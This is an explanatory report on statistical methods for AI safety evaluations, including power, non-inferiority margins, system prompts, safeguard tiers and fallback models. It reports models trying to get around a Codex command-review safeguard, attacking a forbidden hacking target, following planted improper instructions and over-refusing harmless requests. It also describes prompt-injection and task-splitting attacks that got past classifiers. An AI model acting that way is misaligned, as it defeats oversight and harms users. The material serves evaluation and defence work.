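Severe violence is a useful example because the scores are close. On 400 prompts, Sol would have failed 38 times and Luna 43 times. In an unpaired calculation, Luna scores 1.25 points lower, with an interval from −2.9 to 5.4, where a negative number means that Luna is better. If both models failed on the same 30 prompts, Sol would have failed alone on eight others and Luna alone on 13. The paired interval would then run from about −1 to 3.5, roughly half as wide, without testing any more prompts. Calculating it requires the result for each prompt, which providers have but rarely publish.

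OpenAI's replay of coding tasks allows a partial check of this kind. On the same 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-6 Sol received 42, a fall of 36%. If no task produced a flag for both models, 108 tasks produced a flag for only one, and a split at least as uneven as 66 to 42 would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Any tasks that produced flags for both would drop out of the comparison, making chance an even less likely explanation. The improvement is therefore fairly convincing, although it took more than 50,000 tasks to produce about 100 informative ones.

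All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts or tasks. They leave out the effect of the grader's wording, which moved scores for some of the models in Zhang's study by more than the width of the intervals in OpenAI's table. They also don't account for kinds of attack missing from the benchmark.

### How many prompts a small change needs

The GPT-6 sizes differ so much on jailbreaks that 400 prompts are enough to reveal most of the gaps. Safety scores on ordinary requests are often close to 100%, where a change of only a point or two may be important, since a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the failure rate.

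The chance that a test will detect a real change of a given size is its power. Testers commonly aim for 80%, along with a 5% risk of declaring a change when there is none. For two separate sets of prompts, the number needed per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ at 0.99 and p₂ at 0.98, n is about 2,300. With 400 prompts, the old version would fail four on average and the new one eight. The test would detect that change only about one time in five, so a provider that ran such a benchmark on every release could miss most one-point falls.

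The number of prompts required grows quickly as scores move away from 100%, because results vary more in the middle of the range. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 14,700 prompts per version, compared with about 680 for a fall from 90% to 85%. The smaller fall raises failures by only a tenth, so a provider might reasonably decide not to look for it.

Pairing helps here too, and it helps more when the versions disagree less often. Suppose a new version fixes some of the old version's failures but adds others, so that the two disagree on 2% of prompts while the score falls from 99% to 98%. About 1,600 shared prompts would then be enough. If the new version kept every old failure and only added new ones, about 800 would be enough. Two sizes of a model will probably disagree more often than two successive versions of the same size, so pairing is likely to help less when comparing sizes.

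A test with no failures also leaves uncertainty. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three).

For 400 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.75%, or one failure in 133. The bound is not very useful for small categories. None of the six models in Zhang's study gave a harmful answer to the 25 harassment requests, but 25 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. Neither model received a flag of severity 4 in OpenAI's 50,319 replayed tasks. The upper bound there is about 0.006%, so a service that handled a million similar tasks a day could still have about 60 such failures daily.

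Tests that are not independent provide much less information. In Gray Swan's automated attack on Claude Sonnet 5, the successes were concentrated in a few of the 40 scenarios. A provider can learn a lot about one scenario from 200 failed attacks on it, but little about the next, so adding new scenarios is usually more informative than repeating old ones. Similarly, 400 rewordings of ten basic requests are far less informative than 400 independent prompts.

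### Showing that a model is no worse

In the GPT-6 card, OpenAI describes several drops in score as not statistically significant, including GPT-6 Sol's on extremism, GPT-6 Luna's on sexual content involving minors, and Luna's on self-harm in the tests for users under 18. Some or all of these drops may be due to chance. But "not statistically significant" means only that a difference this large could plausibly arise if the two versions were equally safe, not that they are equally safe.

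Suppose an old version of a model refuses 39 of 40 harmful requests and a new version refuses 36. Failures have risen from one to four, but the usual test finds no significant difference because 40 prompts are too few. A provider that releases a model unless it finds a significant regression can therefore make release easier by using a smaller benchmark.

A non-inferiority test avoids this. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. The provider first states a margin, the largest fall it would accept. It then calculates the interval for the difference, and passes the new version only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The starting assumption is that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the provider needs enough evidence to reject it. A small benchmark produces a wide interval, so the new version usually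 fails.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about Sol and Luna on severe violence. The unpaired interval for Luna's shortfall ran from −2.9 to 5.4 points, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But if a provider required Luna to be at most three points worse than Sol, the test would not have shown this, because the interval extends above three. Luna would pass with a margin of six points.

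Narrower margins require more prompts. If two versions both refuse 99% of harmful requests, showing with 80% power that the new one is less than one percentage point worse takes about 1,550 prompts per version without pairing. Halving the margin raises that to about 6,200. A provider will probably want to reserve narrow margins for categories where a single failure could do great harm.

The margin also has to suit the starting score. A one-point fall from Luna's score of 73.8% on high-risk biology jailbreaks would add about 4% to the failures, while the same fall from 99% would double them. The provider should choose the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise it can pick one that the new model happens to meet.

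Small permitted losses can build up. If a company allows a one-point fall at each release and compares each model only with the last, five releases could lower a score from 99% to 94% without any release failing the comparison. Comparing every release with the same older model would prevent this, but the company would have to keep that model available and run it again whenever the benchmark changes.

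Some declines are clear enough to need no margin. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, as saying that the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance. According to thezvi, the adjustment recovered only part of the lost resistance.

### Reading the failures

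Statistics can establish that two scores differ, but finding out why usually requires reading the responses. On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2, 3.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and its answers were about 45% shorter. They covered fewer of the details that graders look for, which OpenAI attributes to their brevity, and the scoring adjustment for length did not make up for this. On HealthBench Consensus, GPT-6 Sol improved by 0.7 points. The drop on the original benchmark looks more like a change in style than a loss of medical knowledge, though the shorter answers may still leave users worse off.

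Good results deserve the same attention as bad ones, especially in small models, which can look safe for the wrong reasons. One such reason is general over-refusal, which OpenAI suspects is behind some of Luna's jailbreak scores. It may well explain Luna's lead over Sol in cybersecurity, because Luna does not seem to be better at recognising harmful cyber requests in general. On a test drawn from real chats, without the jailbreak prompts, Luna scored 0.951 for safety and Sol scored 0.957.

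A rough calculation suggests that indiscriminate refusal is not the whole explanation, though. If Luna handled each cyber jailbreak as Sol did but also refused a random share of all requests, that share would have to be about 38% to raise Sol's 79.8% to Luna's 87.5%. Luna refused only 4.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 3.6% for Sol and 2.2% for Astra. Luna may be much more likely to refuse prompts that look like attacks, or it may fail to follow some of the more complicated ones. OpenAI could separate these explanations by writing harmless requests in the same style as the jailbreaks and counting how many Luna refuses.

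Over-refusal also fails to protect Luna in biology, where protection matters most. Luna refused more harmless biology requests than the other two GPT-6 models, yet more biology jailbreaks succeeded against it. A provider that saw only the over-refusal rate or only the jailbreak score would miss one of these problems, and making the model refuse more often would not solve both.

A small model can also appear well behaved because it fails to reach the situation meant to tempt it. Luna, for example, missed OpenAI's planted message board in 24% of runs. Sol followed the improper instructions in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. If Luna had done so equally often after finding the board, its rate over all runs would have been only 8.4%.

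OpenAI's remedy of excluding the runs in which a model missed the board leaves less evidence about Luna, so Luna's zero is weaker than a zero from the same number of runs with Astra. With 100 runs of each model, for example, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3.9% for Luna and 3.1% for a model that found the board 96 times. The runs in which Luna found the board may also have been unusually easy. Starting every model with the board already open would give them all the same opportunity, but testers would no longer learn how often each model finds such a board by itself.

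A model may get far enough in a test to be tempted to misbehave, and try, but lack the skill to succeed. Codex has a safeguard called Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands and can block them. OpenAI tested what the GPT-6 models did after a block, in some cases with the safeguard set up so badly that a model could get around it. Luna tried to get around it in some runs but never succeeded, while Astra and Sol never tried. Counting only successful evasions would have given all three models a score of zero and hidden Luna's attempts.

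The earlier generation shows the same effect with larger numbers. In the test with the forbidden hacking target, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, while GPT-5.6 Luna attacked it in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. Sol attacked about three times as often as Luna but succeeded more than five times as often, because Luna failed in half of its attacks. Successes are the better measure of immediate harm, but a provider comparing the behaviour of small and large models needs to count attempts, which better indicate how a model would behave if it were more capable.

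## System prompts, apps and programming interfaces

A system prompt can change a model's answer because the model receives it along with the user's question. Each time a user sends a message, the software around the model combines it with the system prompt, descriptions of any tools and the conversation so far. The model has no memory between requests, so the software resends all of this at every turn.

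### The same weights on two surfaces

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with no system prompt and with a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt to measure the prompt's effect. It left out the classifiers and monitoring that protect the finished products, so any difference between the two results should come from the prompt or from chance.

Some of the tests use single messages covering 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Others use whole conversations. For these, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

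| Test of Fable 5.1's weights | API, no system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all areas: harmless responses | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Harmless requests, all areas: refusals | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Disordered eating, single messages: harmless responses | 95.69% (± 0.96) | 99.43% (± 0.36) |
| Self-harm, single messages: harmless responses | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 100% |
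| Self-harm, conversations handled appropriately | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety, conversations handled appropriately | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Elections, conversations handled appropriately | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

On harmful requests across all areas, the model failed more than eight times as often without the prompt, even at the ends of the margins of error that bring the two failure rates closest together.

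The largest gain was in conversations about self-harm. The margins are consistent with a test of about 50 conversations, in which the model would have behaved appropriately in 30 without the prompt and 47 with it. With so few conversations, the true gain could be from about 18 to 50 points, but the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. Single messages on the same subject showed almost no sign of the problem, because the model responded harmlessly to 99.30% of them without the prompt.

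A conversation could count as a failure even if the model did not encourage self-harm. Anthropic's reviewers found that some answers discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but also implied that self-harm was a way of coping or agreed with the user's fears about seeking help. On other subjects, the reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. The system prompt may help so much in long conversations partly because it stays in the input at every turn.

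The prompt made no measurable difference to conversations about elections. Anthropic's results for the previous generation give a rough idea of how much such scores vary by chance. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model and should behave identically without a system prompt or safeguards, but they scored 88% and 93% on elections, and 58% and 54% on self-harm. Differences of about five points in these tests therefore mean little.

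### A repair outside the weights

The claude.ai system prompt includes instructions that address specific weaknesses in the model. Before launch, Anthropic added wording to stop Fable 5.1 from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. An older instruction is meant to keep the model from giving precise diet figures to users who show signs of disordered eating. A provider can change a prompt much faster than it can retrain a model, so editing the prompt is a natural way to fix a problem found shortly before release.

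If Anthropic wrote the new wording after reading failed conversations, then tested it on the same scenarios, the 94% score may be somewhat higher than the model would achieve on new ones. Testing on a second set of scenarios that the prompt's writers have not seen would show how well the new wording generalises.

The prompt's effect also varies between models. The next table shows the share of harmful requests on which each model failed, calculated from Anthropic's harmless response rates.

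| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 11.3 |

Fable 5.1 has the worst result of the four on the API but is nearly tied for the best on claude.ai, where Opus 5 comes last. A developer who chose a model by its safety in the chat app could therefore pick the one whose safety depends most on the app's system prompt. No fixed correction would turn a chat-app score into an API score, so the provider has to test both.

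A system prompt can hide improvements as well as weaknesses. On the API, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The claude.ai prompt tells the model to treat political views even-handedly. With that prompt, Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent models, so testing only on claude.ai would have missed most of the improvement in the weights.

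The prompt raised over-refusal by 0.34 points, far less than its gain on harmful requests, but it could still affect more harmless requests because they are probably far more common. If 1% of 10,000 messages on sensitive subjects were harmful, the prompt would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 refusals of harmless questions, or roughly seven refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That trade-off is good if the answers are dangerous, but worse for a drug charity, whose ordinary advice on safer use might count as a failure under Anthropic's strict grading.

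Later Claude models have some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. Such requests also accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API. thezvi notes that Fable 5.2, released in November, slipped on some harmlessness measures, but he is not worried because most rates remain very high and he suspects the grading is often at fault.

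Results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work, also differed between surfaces. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a harmless response rate of 99.71% with the claude.ai prompt, and an over-refusal rate of 0.82%, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. But the model's handling of conversations about weapons got worse on the API without a system prompt. Developers who process large volumes of text are likely to use a model like this through the API, so the chat-app figures may be less relevant to them.

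### Prompts that developers write

When a provider uses its own system prompt to correct a weakness in a model, the weakness remains in the weights. Developers who do not supply similar instructions will still have it in their products, although the provider's other safeguards may catch some of the failures.

In some child-safety conversations on the API, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave specific details of how abusers groom children when users claimed an academic or protective purpose. Anthropic judged that the details would not meaningfully help an abuser, because protective literature already contains them, but it encouraged API developers to put safeguards in their system prompts. It gave similar advice for products whose users may be in distress. According to Help Net Security, it also advises developers who use Haiku 5.5 to add safeguards. For most developers this is only advice, but business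 customers that serve minors must meet additional requirements.

Many products built on the API probably match neither configuration that Anthropic tested. The system prompt for a tutoring or companionship app might set the model's name, tone and task without mentioning self-harm. Such an app might score between 60% and 94% on self-harm conversations, but it could also score lower, because a developer's prompt can make a model behave worse than it would with no prompt.

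Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. A developer building a history game might write that framing into the system prompt, where it would apply to every user.

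A provider cannot test prompts that developers have not yet written, so much of this testing falls to the developers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, recommends that they run their own evaluations each time they change the reasoning effort. It also recommends reviewing prompts written for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, because the new model behaves differently in several ways.

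Much of the guide covers performance problems, such as unfinished tasks and agents that ask for unnecessary approvals. Some of its advice is to remove lines from prompts. A developer who deletes cautious wording to make an agent more efficient could also remove an instruction that prevented harm. A productivity test would not detect this, so the developer would need to repeat the safety tests too.

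Such tests can be small when the effect is large. About 180 harmful requests per version would give the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement as big as the one from the claude.ai prompt. For self-harm conversations, about 20 per version would be enough. Writing realistic scenarios and judging the answers is harder, and a small company may have no one qualified to do it. Providers could help by publishing more of their tests, as Anthropic has done with its 1,350 pairs of political prompts.

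A developer's improved prompt may not reach every conversation. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic's API can reject a stored conversation if the developer has changed the system prompt since the model's earlier reasoning. The guide therefore tells developers to change the system prompt only in new conversations, or to put the new instructions in the latest turn of an old one. A developer who overlooks the second option could leave users who return to long conversations with the old prompt.

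### Averaging over thinking modes

Some models can answer with or without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers may switch it off to save time and money. For its harmful-request tests, Anthropic combines the results from both modes into one figure when both are available. Fable 5.1 always uses thinking on both surfaces, so its figure covers only answers given with thinking.

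Suppose a provider sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model in each mode. The model fails on 10 with thinking on and 70 with thinking off, so its combined harmless response rate is 96%. A second model fails on 40 in each mode and also scores 96%. The first model is safer with thinking on and the second is safer with it off, but developers couldn't tell this from the published combined rate.

The combined figure also gives both modes equal weight, regardless of how often customers use each. If customers switched thinking off for nine requests in ten, the first model would fail on 6.4% of harmful requests, not 4%. And if a new version failed on none with thinking on but 80 with it off, its combined score would stay at 96% even though it had become worse in the mode that most customers used.

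Comparisons between generations can go wrong too. If the first model's successor always used thinking, and behaved exactly as the old model did with thinking on, it would score 99% to the old model's 96% without being any better. Claude Opus 5.5 may be a real example, because its users cannot switch thinking off (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026), while Opus 5's score may combine both modes. Opus 5's margin of error on self-harm conversations through the API was 9 points, compared with 14 for Fable 5.1, which is about the difference expected if Opus 5 was tested on twice as many conversations.

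If Opus 5's score combines results with and without thinking, the small decline from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 understates the change for people who always used thinking if thinking makes the model safer, and overstates it if thinking makes the model less safe. Reporting separate figures for each mode would settle the question without further testing.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. One question describes two book-club organisers, aged 78 and 22, and asks which was forgetful. If the text does not say, the right answer is "unknown". Anthropic reports BBQ results with thinking off for models that offer both modes, and with thinking on for models that always think. On questions where the text did contain the answer, Mythos 5.1 scored 89.9% with thinking on and Sonnet 5 scored 72.4%. If Sonnet 5 answered without thinking, part of the gap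 may be due to the difference in thinking mode.

### Access routes and web search

Outside researchers can also compare a provider's app with its API, although they do not control the provider's system prompt. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT, where it was then the default for logged-out users, with the matching model on OpenAI's API.

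They took 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with seven categories of safety question. They asked each of the 401 questions six times on each surface, three with web search on and three with it off. They collected all 4,812 responses within one week to limit the effect of any updates.

Without search, ChatGPT was about two or three points less accurate than the API on both benchmarks, though only the difference on SafetyBench was statistically significant. Search had a larger effect. It lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one benchmark it made ChatGPT the more accurate of the two. One possible reason for the decline is that a search engine cannot reveal which of two invented people was forgetful, and the extra text may make a model more likely to guess.

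The chat app did worse than the API at answering multiple-choice questions here, whereas claude.ai did better than the API at declining to help with harm in Anthropic's tests. These results don't conflict, because the tasks are different, but they show that a chat app is not necessarily safer on every measure.

The accuracy figures also don't capture some of the differences between the surfaces. Encarnación and colleagues excluded refusals from those figures and reported them separately. They found that the model often refused a prompt in one setting but answered it in another. With search on, ChatGPT and the API often cited different sources, even when they chose the same answer. The researchers also cite a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, which found that two ChatGPT models differed between the app and the API in how often they pushed back against users or flattered them over several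 turns.

Some of the variation came from differences between runs on the same surface. In the least consistent condition, the model's three answers were not all the same on 21% of prompts. In those cases, at least two of the three pairs of answers disagree, so two runs in that condition would disagree on at least 14% of prompts on average.

A tester who ran each prompt once in the app and once on the API could get different results even if the choice between them had no effect, because answers to the same prompt can vary between runs. Encarnación and colleagues therefore compared disagreement between the app and the API with disagreement between repeated runs on each. A provider that wants to know which prompts are riskier on the API than in its app needs the same baseline, so it must run each prompt at least twice on both.

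## Safeguard levels and fallback models

A system prompt influences how a model answers, while the safeguards around the model can stop it from answering or send the request to a different model. How readily they do so depends on the user's access tier.

### From the first check to the fallback answer

When a system administrator asks Claude Fable 5.1 how an attacker would exploit a hole in her web server, Anthropic screens the exchange for harmful cyber requests in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the exchange, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

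This design saves money because the larger classifier reads only some of the traffic, but nothing downstream can correct the probe's misses. If the probe flagged 98% of harmful requests and the classifier caught 98% of those, the system would catch about 96%, while a tester who sent requests directly to the classifier would measure 98%.

When safeguards block a request in most of Anthropic's apps, Anthropic has an older model answer and tells the user about the switch. For Fable 5.2, it sends blocked cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to configure the fallback themselves.

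Other measures apply to the account rather than to a single exchange. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of all Fable and Mythos traffic partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Another OpenAI safeguard, called safety context, combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. A benchmark that sends single prompts from a new account does not test any of these measures.

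### How access tiers change the path

| User | What changes | Errors to test for |
|---|---|---|
| General user of Fable | Strict cyber and biology classifiers, with a fallback model | Missed harmful requests, blocked harmless ones, unsafe fallback answers |
| Vetted security worker | Looser cyber safeguards | Permissions that reach other people or other fields |
| Vetted biologist | Looser biology safeguards | Permissions that reach other people or other fields |
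| OpenAI user thought to be under 18 | Stricter model behaviour and extra product limits | Teenagers treated as adults, adults treated as teenagers |

Vetting covers one field at a time. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give approved biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. If the safeguards in each of these two fields can be strict or relaxed, there are four combinations. Testing only the strictest and the loosest would not show whether each permission affects only its own field. A tester could check this by sending cyber requests from an account with biology permissions and confirming that the system still blocks them.

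Permissions can also reach unvetted people through other people and software. A vetted company might build Mythos into an internal tool that its unvetted staff use. If a vetted user's agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, the attacker who wrote them may be able to use that user's permissions. Testers should check whether an unvetted Claude Security customer can get Mythos to do anything beyond scanning and repairing code, such as write an exploit.

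The under-18 tier differs from the others because much of the change is in the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits on content such as romantic roleplay and dangerous challenges when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The product also hides some sensitive content and gives parents controls. OpenAI ran its under-18 tests with these protections on, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories.

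Those scores measure how the model responds after the system has identified a user as a teenager. Suppose the system recognises 80% of teenagers, and the model handles 95% of difficult requests properly under the teenage rules but only 70% under the adult ones. Teenagers would then get a proper response to 90% of difficult requests. Better age prediction could raise that figure by up to five points without any change to the model, but it would not affect the published score.

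### Missed requests and false alarms

Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's fixed collection of harmful cyber exchanges, while Sonnet 5's classifiers missed some requests to find flaws in compiled programs. A perfect score on a fixed collection is weak evidence that classifiers will stop attackers who change their approach after a block, so Anthropic also tested the system with an automated attacker, a helpful-only model with 400 calls to Fable. The attacker could see when it had been blocked, return to an earlier point and try something else. An automatic check determined whether it had completed a task such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

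The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on a similar effort by hand. Its testers sent more than 6,500 requests to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws, and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of these, the testers split the task into parts that looked educational or defensive and never showed Fable the overall goal. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit, but a weaker model without the same safeguards had to supply the decisive steps.

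Anthropic allows each of those partial requests, so a classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time is unlikely to block them. The company expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. Having the same testers attempt the same exploits with only the weaker model would show whether that is true.

Blocks on harmless requests are easier to find. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that, soon after Fable 5 came out, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model. False alarms also reduce capability scores. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cyber attacks.

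Most blocks will be false alarms if harmful requests are rare, even with a good classifier. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. A provider could therefore remove most blocks without losing any protection. It could also lose much of its protection with almost no change in the number of blocks.

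Anthropic tested for false alarms on defensive coding by sampling real cyber-related traffic from two older models and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real traffic is a good source of harmless requests because testers are unlikely to think of everything people ask. But it leaves out security workers who had already stopped using Claude because of the blocks.

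### When the fallback model is weaker

Rerouting a request to the older model protects the public from what the stronger model can do, but the user then depends on the older model's defences. Anthropic recorded which model was answering when each attack succeeded in its prompt injection tests. The results below are for Fable 5.1 without the extra injection defences. The last two fallback rates are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

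| Test | Share answered by a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on the fallback | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks from public competitions | 23% | 0.06% (1 of 1,653) | 0.07% (4 of 5,471) |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | about 12% (21 of about 176) | about 0.9% (8 of about 924) |

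In the coding tests, the cyber classifier sent most of the work to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. As a result, Fable 5.1 looked much worse than Sonnet 5, a cheaper model with no fallback in those tests. The older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% on Sonnet 5.

paddo concludes that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. That is true of the two coding tests, but four of the five breaks in the competition test and eight of the 29 in the browsing test were on Fable itself.

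The table probably exaggerates how much weaker the fallback is. Gray Swan had trained its coding attacker on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic's browsing attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7, so both sets of attacks may work especially well against Opus 4.8. The cyber classifier also reroutes only some attempts, and these may be the more dangerous ones. Running the rerouted attempts on Fable with the classifier off would separate the model's effect from that of this selection.

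The choice of fallback model also seems to matter. In the browsing test, attacks succeeded in 20 of the roughly 121 attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8, but in only one of the roughly 55 that fell back to Opus 5. Anthropic could send cyber requests to a model that resists injection better, but a newer model may also be more useful to an attacker.

The extra defences offset much of the weakness. Probes that inspect web pages and files for hidden instructions cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against the Fable system from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browsing test, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded once Anthropic turned on the probes and a second check on the agent's actions. Developers who use the API without such defences are more exposed to these attacks.

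### Anthropic's audit of the full system

Anthropic also tested how rerouting affects behaviour more generally. In its automated audit, an investigator model places the tested model in invented situations, plays the user, and looks for misconduct such as deception or help with crime. Another model then scores the record on several dozen measures. For the main audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations, some of which had the model use real tools inside isolated computers.

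For the full-system audit, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with all its classifiers and fallback models. It compared this system to Mythos 5.1, which ran without fallback models and with every classifier except the cyber ones. The Fable system did slightly worse on several measures, including overall misaligned behaviour, because the older fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic adds that these older models are less able to give dangerous help, and that at such low scores the measures mostly reflect a willingness to give slight assistance.

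The comparison does not isolate the effect of a less aligned fallback model, because the two systems also handled blocks differently. A block ended the conversation with Mythos, so the model had no further chance to misbehave, while conversations with Fable continued after a block. Some of the regression could therefore have appeared even if the fallback had been as well aligned as Fable. A third run, in which blocks also ended conversations with Fable, would measure that part.

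The full-system audit used only about 720 investigations per model, compared with 4,100 in the main audit. Confidence intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, so those in the full-system audit are about 2.4 times as wide, other things being equal. An average with a margin of error of 0.05 points in the main audit would have a margin of about 0.12 in the full-system audit.

Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss in a smaller audit. If a system did something seriously wrong in one investigation in 1,000, the behaviour would have a 98% chance of appearing at least once in the main audit, but only a 51% chance in the smaller one.

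Only the investigations that trigger a fallback contain information about it, which reduces the useful sample further. If a tenth of them did, that sample would be 72 conversations. If the fallback model scored half a point worse in those conversations on the audit's ten-point scale, the overall average would worsen by only 0.05 points, which the smaller audit could easily miss. Reporting the rerouted conversations separately would make such a difference visible.

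The smaller audit also left out the real tools and consisted of conversations in which the investigator made up the results of any actions. Switching models could cause the most trouble in long tasks with real tools, since the fallback has to continue work that a stronger model planned. The injection tests, which did use agents, found much larger differences between Fable and its fallbacks. Anthropic's description of the regressions as minor is reasonable for chat, but the audit is weak evidence about agents.

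### Testing the model alone or the whole system

OpenAI leaves system-level safeguards out of its main safety benchmarks, but its under-18 tests include the protections for that group, and it tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with safety context as well. Anthropic also leaves production safeguards out of its harmful-request tests, but it included the blocking classifiers and fallbacks in its injection tests of Fable 5.1.

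The main reason to test the model without its filter is that the filter can hide a decline in the model's own refusals, as it would have done with the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that SecureBio tested. If the filter later fails or an attacker gets past it, those refusals are the remaining protection.

When a benchmark is run through a provider's API, its prompts may not reach the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), an automatically updated benchmark with 335 categories of risk taken from laws and policies, sent 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages to each of 14 models. It scored a refusal as 1, a partial answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 because API filtering blocked every prompt before the model could respond.

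The scores therefore don't reflect either model's own behaviour, and would not change if one model became much worse at refusing. They are also surprisingly uniform. The categories include academic dishonesty and advice on regulated subjects such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5, the next safest model overall, scored only 0.42. A filter meant for weapons and hacking would not normally stop every such request. The providers may have reacted to an account that was sending one harmful prompt after another, or the filters may be very broad. *AIR-BENCH Live* did not include harmless requests, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

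Testing a model without its safeguards overstates the danger to the public where filters work well. In Anthropic's child-safety tests, for instance, Mythos 5.1 gave some technical help with systems for producing abusive material in a few cases, and production safeguards reduced how often this happened. Testing the model alone also misses problems that the safeguards create, including false alarms and answers from a weaker fallback model.

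A provider can't work out the whole system's failure rate by testing its parts separately. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 5% of attacks and the filter misses 2%. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 0.1% of attacks. But a disguise that gets an attack past the filter may also work on the model. If the model failed on every attack that the filter missed, the rate would be 2%, or 20 times as high. The provider has to test the two together to find the actual rate.

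It makes sense to send the same prompts to the model alone and to the full system, and to record which layer stopped each one. Outsiders often can't do this. Anthropic, for example, now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, for security reasons. This guards against misuse of a dangerous model during testing, but the public must rely more on the company's own results for the model without those classifiers.

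### Outside tests of Claude Fable 5

Independent testers ran into these problems when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. They also had little time, because Anthropic suspended access for everyone on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on the model, and did not restore access until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

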